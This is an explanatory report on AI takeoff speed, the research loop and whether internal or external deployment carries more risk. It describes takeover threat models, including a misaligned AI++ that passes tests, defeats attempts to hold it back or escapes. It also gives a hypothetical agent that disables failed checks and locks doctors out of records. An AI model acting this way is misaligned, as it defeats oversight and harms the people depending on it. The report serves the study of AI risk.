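# How assumptions about AI takeoff speed bear on whether internal or external deployment carries more risk

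## Background: takeoff, the research loop and the two kinds of deployment

Companies that develop advanced AI use their systems inside the company, often to build the next system, and also offer them to the rest of the world. Both uses carry risks, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which carries more. Their answers seem to depend on how quickly they expect AI to improve once it reaches roughly human ability.

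Two equally capable models could be deployed in different ways. The researchers who built the first keep it to themselves for six months and use it only in their own work. The second is released immediately to millions of firms and households, which let it write their software, answer their medical questions and keep their books. If AI improves slowly, the second model looks more dangerous, because millions of users can change far more in six months than the few thousand people using the first. If AI can improve very fast, six months might be long enough for those few thousand people, with the model's help, to build something far more capable than anything the public has seen.

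Both kinds of deployment already happen. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. Revenue is a rough gauge of external use. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of that year.

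### How companies build AI, and what AI now does in the work

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of how the company works, divides it into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and monitoring model training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a finer breakdown from Epoch AI, in which a team decides what to work on, designs the idea or piece of engineering, builds the code and datasets, runs the training or test, analyzes the results, and communicates them to colleagues. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

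AI agents now take part in most of this. An agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files and work through a task of many steps without a person typing each instruction. In 2023, Anthropic's staff were still copying short snippets of code out of a chatbot. By May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days of work.

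By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028.

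People still make most of the high-level decisions. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produce, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic describes a similar split in an April 2026 experiment that asked agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

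All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and some make the gains look larger than they are. For instance, Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Still, agents plainly do much of the work of building the next generation of agents.

In the research loop, AI systems do AI R&D, which produces better systems, which do more of the R&D. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that older technologies have loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work of producing its next generation it could do itself. It also matters which part of the work improves, because new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction,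 whereas a company that finds a better algorithm or better training data can use the improved model in its own research almost at once. If the loop sharply accelerated progress through software advances alone, without more or better chips, that would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think this is possible but consider the evidence so far preliminary.

### Takeoff

The idea dates back to at least the mid-1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

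The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of AI takeoff most of its present vocabulary. In an answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he described a "seed AI" that rewrites itself into something smarter, each cycle faster than the last, until it reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. He added that the transition might instead be "more gradual and multi-polar", with no single system in the lead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he focused on the duration of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. (Many people now also use the word for the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming, which may not be the same period.) How long takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts, so someone can think that human-level AI is fifty years away and that takeoff will last a month.

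Bostrom's model of the process is a single fraction, as *Superintelligence 6*, an installment of an online reading group on the book, sets it out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. While humans supply the effort, optimization power grows only as fast as people hire researchers and spend money. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, each improvement to the system increases the effort available for the next one, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

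The speed of takeoff depends on how much of its own improvement a project can supply. In the reading group's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working time, so the change saves them 0.05% of their time and Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback loop is too weak to notice. Chan and colleagues cite a figure that Anthropic has published for its own R&D, where AI systems completed 26% of the work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. That is still a minority of the work, and it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 0.5% for Google, but it is far larger.

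Bostrom concluded that takeoff would probably be fast or moderate. *Superintelligence 6*, an early response, lays out the argument in ten steps and does not accept it. The step it finds most disputable is the assumption that either crossover lies close to human-level ability or growth would be explosive even before crossover.

The terms have since changed meaning. For Bostrom, a fast takeoff took minutes, hours or days, and a slow one took decades or centuries. Fast takeoff now generally means one that lasts months or less, usually driven by AI systems improving AI software. Slow takeoff means one that lasts years or decades, in which weaker AI changes the world before stronger AI arrives. (Speed can refer to several quantities, such as AI capability or the size of the economy, and one can grow quickly while another grows slowly.) Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across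 firms, households and institutions, plays a large role in a slow takeoff. Anthropic describes an extreme version in which AI progress stalls and the world absorbs the models it already has. The company thinks a stall is unlikely, but would still expect major changes if one happened, with firms of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

### Internal and external deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. External deployment is use by anyone else, whether customers, the public, other firms or governments. Pistillo calls internal deployment an umbrella term. A company may keep a model in-house for a few months or for the model's whole life, use it in the legal department or to design its successor, and give it small, self-contained jobs or let it work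 alone for long stretches.

The word "only" makes the definition too narrow for questions about the research loop. A company doesn't stop using a model in its own laboratories when it starts selling it, and a model on sale can feed the loop as well as a secret one can. It is therefore more useful to count any use inside the developing company as internal deployment, even if outsiders also have the model. The same model can then be deployed both internally and externally, though Stix and colleagues note that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get.

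Some arrangements fall between internal and external deployment. A company can give a model to a handful of selected partners before, or instead of, selling it to the public. The researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, whose definition Pistillo quotes, still call a model internal when a few outside experts have access to it. A company can also give a government access that the public does not have. Stix and colleagues mention that AI companies could go further and merge with a government project or become partly state-owned. Officials or soldiers could then use a system that is closed to the public.

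The most important case for this report is a company that sells a weaker system and keeps a stronger one for itself. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal system and the best system the public can use. Some gap is unavoidable, since a new model exists inside the company before it exists anywhere else. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would widen it on purpose. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labor these companies have, so a system that can do their work may be worth more as a researcher than as a product, and a leading company could use it to extend its lead. Revenue figures for 2026 show no retreat from selling AI to outsiders, but they don't measure the gap, because sales can grow quickly even while a company keeps its best model internal.

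Lawmakers have also begun to distinguish internal from external deployment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. When Pistillo wrote about the EU's AI Act in May 2026, it was still unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment.

### The catastrophes at issue

The debate over whether internal or external deployment carries more risk is mostly about very large harms, and four come up often. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Concentration of power means that one person or a small group uses AI to gain control that existing checks cannot limit. Catastrophic misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm on a huge scale, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose more and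 more influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover.

Writers on internal deployment tend to start from the top of that list. Stix and colleagues cover only loss of control and a company's undetected accumulation of power, and they say that they leave out other important threats. Chan and colleagues cover both of these and add biological and cyber attacks, which a burst of AI progress could make possible before defenses are ready. Gradual disempowerment belongs to a different scenario, in which nothing dramatic happens in any laboratory. The forum post *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* addresses readers who find a slow takeoff reassuring. Its author grants most of their optimistic assumptions but still expects that most people alive today will, within their natural lifespans, face an outcome they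 would find "quite sad". The author admits to not being very confident in this argument.

### The thesis

Together, these points suggest that people who expect a fast, software-driven takeoff should see the greatest danger inside the companies that build AI, while those who expect a slow takeoff should see it outside, in the economy and society that adopt the technology.

That is two claims. The first is that knowing the speed of takeoff would give good evidence about where the danger lies. The second is that people who hold a given belief about takeoff speed tend to hold the corresponding belief about where the danger lies. Either could be true without the other. Bostrom, for example, listed the steepness of the takeoff and the fraction of the world economy that would take part in it as related but distinct questions.

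## Takeoff speed is several different quantities

Two people can agree about every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was fast. One might measure how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another, while the other measures how quickly the economy changes or how soon new kinds of machines appear. Anyone who uses takeoff speed to argue that internal or external deployment is riskier therefore has to say which speed they mean.

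### Time between two levels of ability

Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is hard to say when either has arrived, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people are generally vague about what would count as a takeoff. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses more precise milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, and makes the company's human researchers obsolete. A superintelligence outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional.

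The length of a takeoff depends on which milestones it is measured between. A forecaster who measures from the Automated Coder gets a longer takeoff than one who measures from the Superhuman AI Researcher, even if they agree on all the dates. The researcher Tom Davidson measures from when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

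Progress can be gradual and still very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, compares the takeoff Davidson describes to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast", because people who hear "slow takeoff" will assume that powerful AI is a long way off.

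### The growth of world output

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world output, which he considered a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling in four years requires about 19%.

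Christiano's slow takeoff is therefore dramatic. His main claim was that in a slow takeoff, AI systems weaker than superintelligence are already useful enough to transform the economy, so AI affects the world more and sooner. In a fast takeoff, the weaker systems matter much less, and the world can look fairly ordinary until the decisive system arrives.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and longtime defender of fast takeoff, expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He thought regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back more than a lack of technology does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help much if approval takes most of the time. He also argued that a system with 95% of the technology could have far less than 95% of the impact. Chimpanzees have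 nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but they cannot build spacecraft. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more and grows if it leads to 1.001, and Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to cross a similar threshold.

Christiano replied that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful. He expected AI's contribution to research to grow gradually until it matched the human contribution. At that point, humans and AI together would make progress about twice as fast as humans alone, and AI's impact would take about a year to double again. The next doublings might take six months and then three. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was about as fast as they were. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress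 well enough to find such a point. Christiano allowed for one kind of hard takeoff, in which people are unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing.

Some of what Christiano described has since happened. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually ones that sped up coding a great deal. Coding tools have roughly followed that path, from snippets that people copied to agents that write most of Anthropic's code. He also expected enormous investment before the threshold, and Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now spending a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and Apollo program combined. This supports his account of the years before the threshold, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale and whose view allows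 the years before it to look a lot like these.

World output can also jump without a jump in the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another forum post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output. If it grows tenfold, total output rises by less than 1%. Another tenfold increase adds 9% of the original output, and a third adds 90%. The AI part grows by the same factor each time, but total output barely changes at first and then rises sharply.

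*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, treats the existence of an intelligence explosion, economic growth and the number of powerful systems as separate questions. It reports that the economist Robin Hanson expects no intelligence explosion but does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but Christiano expects many comparably powerful systems and Yudkowsky expects one or a few.

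### Progress in physical technology

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests a different measure, based on progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields in 2028, how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, will the fields make in each calendar year?

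On the fast view Cotra describes, AI that fully automates AI R&D becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly improves during that time, because the AI is improving software. The resulting system then takes months or even days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement accelerates only once machines have also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. People see changes in the physical world before AI can fully automate science, and the world becomes unrecognizable over several years.

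So a takeoff can be fast inside a data center while the world outside looks unchanged. Over some months, researchers at one company might watch their AI systems go from roughly matching them to far surpassing them, while cars, power stations and hospitals barely change. Cotra notes that a graph of AI capability would climb quickly but smoothly over the same period. She prefers to graph physical technology because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

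Her yardstick also helps explain why people who agree about when AI will arrive can disagree about its dangers. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country or company could probably impose its will on everyone else, whereas the same lead is just a commercial advantage if AI only makes research modestly faster. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

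The fast view assumes that rapid progress in AI will also speed up technology in general, which might not happen. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, since it would still have to run physical experiments, establish supply chains for specialized materials and comply with regulations. In that case, AI capabilities would have advanced quickly inside the data center, but the rest of the world would change more slowly.

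### What drives the acceleration

A takeoff's speed is also separate from its source. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research institute Forethought distinguish a software explosion, an AI-technology explosion and a full-stack explosion.

A software explosion runs on existing chips, so one company with enough of them could do it alone. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also improves the chips. That brings in the companies that design chips, the companies that manufacture them and the suppliers of the manufacturing equipment, which are few in number but spread across several countries. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build more chips, along with the factories and power plants this requires. Mining companies, construction firms, robot makers and electricity suppliers all have to take part, as do the governments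 that grant them permits. (AI systems might also improve by learning from their users, which would bring customers into the loop.)

These are the fewest actors that could do it. Several companies could go through a software explosion at once, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that none would necessarily pull ahead if they all accelerated together. It also describes a hardware explosion in which no individual AI becomes smarter. The AIs design better and cheaper hardware, which lets more of them run, and the larger population designs hardware faster still.

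The loops take different amounts of time to complete. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an AI could take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. A better way to train the next model takes months to produce results, and replacing the current method of printing the finest chips would take decades. Short loops don't necessarily produce large improvements, though. Ord doubts that a fixed model could improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its scaffold, because most of what limits it would stay the same.

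### The mathematics of the software loop

Most models of the software loop borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of software and L the amount of research labor:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a

The exponent a describes how much extra labor helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

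growth rate = A^(−b) × L^a

If b is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time software doubles.

Full automation changes this because L now depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = kA for some constant k, and

growth rate = k^a × A^(a−b)

Now define the returns to research effort as r = a/b. Since a − b = b(r − 1), this becomes

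growth rate = k^a × A^(b(r−1))

The exponent is positive only if r is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^a, but it also makes further progress 2^b times harder. If r is above 1, the gain in output exceeds the added difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats r as critical to both the pace of progress and the kind of growth that results.

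In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents across these three subfields, which gave a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and then calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if nothing else slowed it.

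The difference between the exponents is 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software advances alone take to double the efficiency of training. The total is

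4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, software would be around 500 times better, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r. With b and the first doubling unchanged, an r of 1.2 stretches the 17 months to about 31, and an r of 1.9 shortens them to about nine. These values of r are only central estimates. The 90% credible intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, where there would be no acceleration, and one of them extends as far as 0.38.

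The value of a, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord explains that economists usually assume a is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The value is more likely high because something else was growing alongside the number of researchers, such as the amount of compute (the chips and chip time available for AI work). If a is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

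On the other hand, the calculation starts from the pace of today's researchers and leaves out any jump when AI replaces them, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of AI R&D tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million after allowing for a tenfold error, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. This assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

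### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues name four main frictions: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

**Diminishing returns.** The model already includes diminishing returns through b, so the question is how far to trust the estimates of r. They come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, only help much at large scale. Progress that depended on more chips may therefore be credited to researchers, which would make r too high. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research labor from the number of people publishing papers, which could push r in either direction.

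Other problems could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, though one genius may be able to do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. And they measure how efficiently companies train models, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently companies run them. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

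**Compute and data.** Researchers test software ideas by running experiments, which need chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labor can replace chips. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits how much extra labor can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" speeds up software progress only about 30 times.

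That ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labor and compute start with equal weight in the formula economists use, unlimited labor multiplies progress by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This is about 30 when σ is 0.83 but only 2 when σ is 0.5, and as σ approaches 0, extra labor stops helping. Most people would still call a thirtyfold speed-up an intelligence explosion, but not a twofold one.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ with two models and got opposite results. In their baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on existing chips. Their other model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. Its estimate of σ is close to 0, and under that assumption a software-driven explosion fails. Suppose that a useful experiment always needs 1% of the compute that goes into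 the largest training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they make the training run more powerful by the same factor, so the next experiment has to be bigger too. The company can never run more than a hundred experiments with the compute for one training run, however many AI researchers it has.

It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they might get better at it. The AI Futures Project similarly puts a lot of weight on research taste, because a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, progress can keep accelerating without more chips. Runs of the project's model range from a takeoff lasting months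 to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute arrives.

In a middle case, compute slows the loop without imposing a hard ceiling. Ho and Whitfill considered an example where compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and labor one-third. Doubling the labor on a fixed stock of chips then raises the total research input by only 26%. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of their original value, which puts them below 1 in the estimate based on AI companies' own inputs. The same cut would reduce even the highest of the central estimates, 1.9, to about 0.6. They conclude that the debate needs experiments more than further modeling. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they achieve.

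*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't use them all to run more AI researchers, because it also has to test the researchers' ideas and train the next model.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can quickly check the results, which is possible in mathematics, coding and much of AI R&D, but mostly not in biology. A software explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research but much less capable elsewhere.

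**Hard-to-automate tasks.** The 17-month calculation begins after full automation, but a few tasks that only humans can do might delay that for a long time. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and humans do the other 10% at their old speed. The whole project then finishes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its 90% can't speed it up further. Cutting the human share to 5% raises the limit to twenty times.

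In this case, takeoff speed depends on how quickly the human part of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency produce more AI research per chip, while gains in capability reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. A company that makes its AI more efficient but no more capable ends up with a huge AI workforce held up by the few people who do the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model of both software and hardware research in which sufficiently fast automation can still lead to explosive growth. But they say there is no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter.

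A large training run can take three months or more. The ninth software doubling in the calculation above takes about two weeks, so most of the later progress would have to come without waiting for a new model to be trained from scratch. A company could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

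The equation contains no such delays. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, and Ord traces the problem to what he calls the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. He proves that infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. This can't happen if even the fastest loop takes a week, however large the improvement each week.

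Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would start at its human-driven rate, accelerate as automation shortened the generation time, settle at a much higher but steady growth rate once the generation time stopped shrinking, and eventually level off. He warns that estimates of r over a short stretch of progress can't show whether the acceleration will continue, since returns could later rise or fall.

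Ord thinks none of this makes the process safe. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, there would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, but each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

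## What it means for a risk to lie inside or outside the lab

The location of a risk can be as ambiguous as the speed of a takeoff. The European Court of Justice had to resolve the same ambiguity in *Bier v Mines de Potasse* (1976). A French mining company had discharged salty waste into the Rhine, and a Dutch plant nursery that watered its crops from the river sued for the damage. European rules allowed the nursery to sue in "the place where the harmful event occurred". The court ruled that this covered both the place where the waste entered the river and the place where the damage occurred, and it let the nursery choose.

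When people say that the risk from AI lies inside or outside the lab, they can mean at least four things:

- where the harm happens
- where its cause arises
- where the point of no return lies, meaning the moment after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe
- where an intervention would do the most good

The answers can differ even for the nursery. The harm happened in the Netherlands but was caused in France. The nursery could still limit the damage after the salt had entered the river, so the point of no return came later than the cause. But its countermeasures were expensive, and the mine might have been a better place to intervene.

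Work on AI risk uses several of these meanings. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from published documents, sorts them partly by when they occur. It places 62% of them after a model's deployment and 13% before. These percentages count every entry equally, however likely or severe the risk, so they are not probabilities. California's SB 53 uses cause as the criterion. Its rule on risks "resulting from the internal use" of models, which Pistillo quotes, would apply to a weapon that employees designed with an unreleased model, even if the weapon killed people on another continent.

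### A takeover in two steps

A 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, *Beware delaying public deployment*, describes a takeover whose harm and cause lie in different places. It has two steps:

1. A company deploys an AI internally. The AI does AI R&D on its own and builds a more capable successor, AI++.
2. The company releases AI++ to the public. If AI++ is able and inclined to take over the world, it does. Otherwise the company deploys it internally, and the process returns to step 1.

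The takeover happens outside the company, after release. But the author thinks that testing AI++ and holding it back until it is safe would probably be too late, because events inside the company would already have settled the outcome. The goals of AI++ depend on the goals of the AI that built it. If that AI was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend, AI++ is likely to be misaligned too. The same reasoning applies if the earlier AI secretly serves one person or a small group.

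In principle, the company could still refuse to release AI++, but the author gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. AI++ might look safe in tests. It might anticipate attempts to hold it back and defeat them, for instance by winning the political fight over its own release. It would also be extremely useful, and competition between companies or countries would push toward release. Even if the company held firm, AI++ might escape, or someone might steal it.

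The argument assumes that tests can't reliably expose a misaligned AI++. If they could, people could still prevent the takeover just before release, and that would be the point of no return. The argument also assumes that goals carry over from one generation of AI to the next. The author suspects that the goals of misaligned AIs persist more than those of aligned ones, but gives no evidence for this.

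A takeover could also happen without a release. The author places the takeover after release because an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside the company. One reader commented that takeover from internally deployed models was probably the much greater risk. The author and the reader disagree about where the takeover would happen, but both see internal deployment as the better place to intervene.

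Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to compare places to intervene. They write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves the extinction probability p, so they recommend asking which one is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid impact, g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, so it makes more sense to lower c by deflecting asteroids beforehand or to lower e by securing food supplies for the survivors.

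The two-step model has a similar structure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company builds a misaligned AI++ capable of takeover, a 95% chance that such an AI gets out, and an 80% chance that it then succeeds. The total risk is about 15%. Halving the chance of building it cuts the total to under 8%. Halving the chance that it gets out would help just as much, but people would have to contain more than half of these AIs instead of one in twenty. The post in effect treats the release of AI++ as close to certain and hard to change, like the spread of the asteroid's damage.

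### The point of no return

The idea that an outcome can be settled well before the harm occurs is older than the two-step model. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote partly for people who were choosing careers and wanted to know how long they had. He told them to look for the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, that day has passed by December 2027, when company and government leaders defer to a misaligned superintelligence. The AI doesn't kill off humanity until 2030, but a career plan that only began to reduce risk in 2029 would already be too late.

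This argument allows for risk inside or outside the lab. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, and there is too little time to persuade competitors not to build and release their own. In another, weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing AI development. In a third, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously. In the last two cases, events outside the lab would settle the outcome, even if the AI that eventually took over came from a lab.

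The same complication applies to the two-step model, in which the decisive moment is the handover of AI R&D to a misaligned AI. If political pressure had already made the handover impossible to stop, the outcome was settled earlier and outside the company.

Whether a risk lies inside or outside the lab also depends on who could still act. Kokotajlo's definition refers to people who work on reducing AI risk, and a company's board might be able to shut down a model long after outside campaigners have lost all influence over it. He also thinks people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case no single day would mark the loss.

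Economic data may provide little warning. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still roughly followed its trend since antiquity. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. AI might similarly gain political power before it changes the economy. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth it to a political faction, whereas automating jobs throughout the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. But a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's measure, which uses world output, could pass its point of no return while the economy still looked fairly normal.

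### Four hard cases

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and runs the model on its own computers to plan cyberattacks. The harm happens outside the company, and poor security inside it is part of the cause. But neither internal nor external deployment need be responsible, since the company has not released the model and the theft could happen even if no employee had ever used it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that the risk of theft makes training a model less reversible than deploying it. A company can stop using a model or withdraw it from sale, but thieves can still take the weights.

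An AI system can be stolen during the months of internal use before its release, and Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call internal systems a prime target for theft. Better security inside the company is the obvious precaution. A theft may not make harm inevitable, however. The company can't recall the copies, but potential victims might still strengthen their defenses before an attack.

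A flaw that enters a model during training can be harder to classify. Suppose a hospital buys an agent to manage its computer systems. In training, the agent learned to get past failed checks by disabling them, and at the hospital it disables a security system and locks doctors out of patient records. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy that classifies risks by the stage where they originate, would place this risk in development. *The AI risk repository* would place it after deployment if it classified the risk by when the harm occurred.

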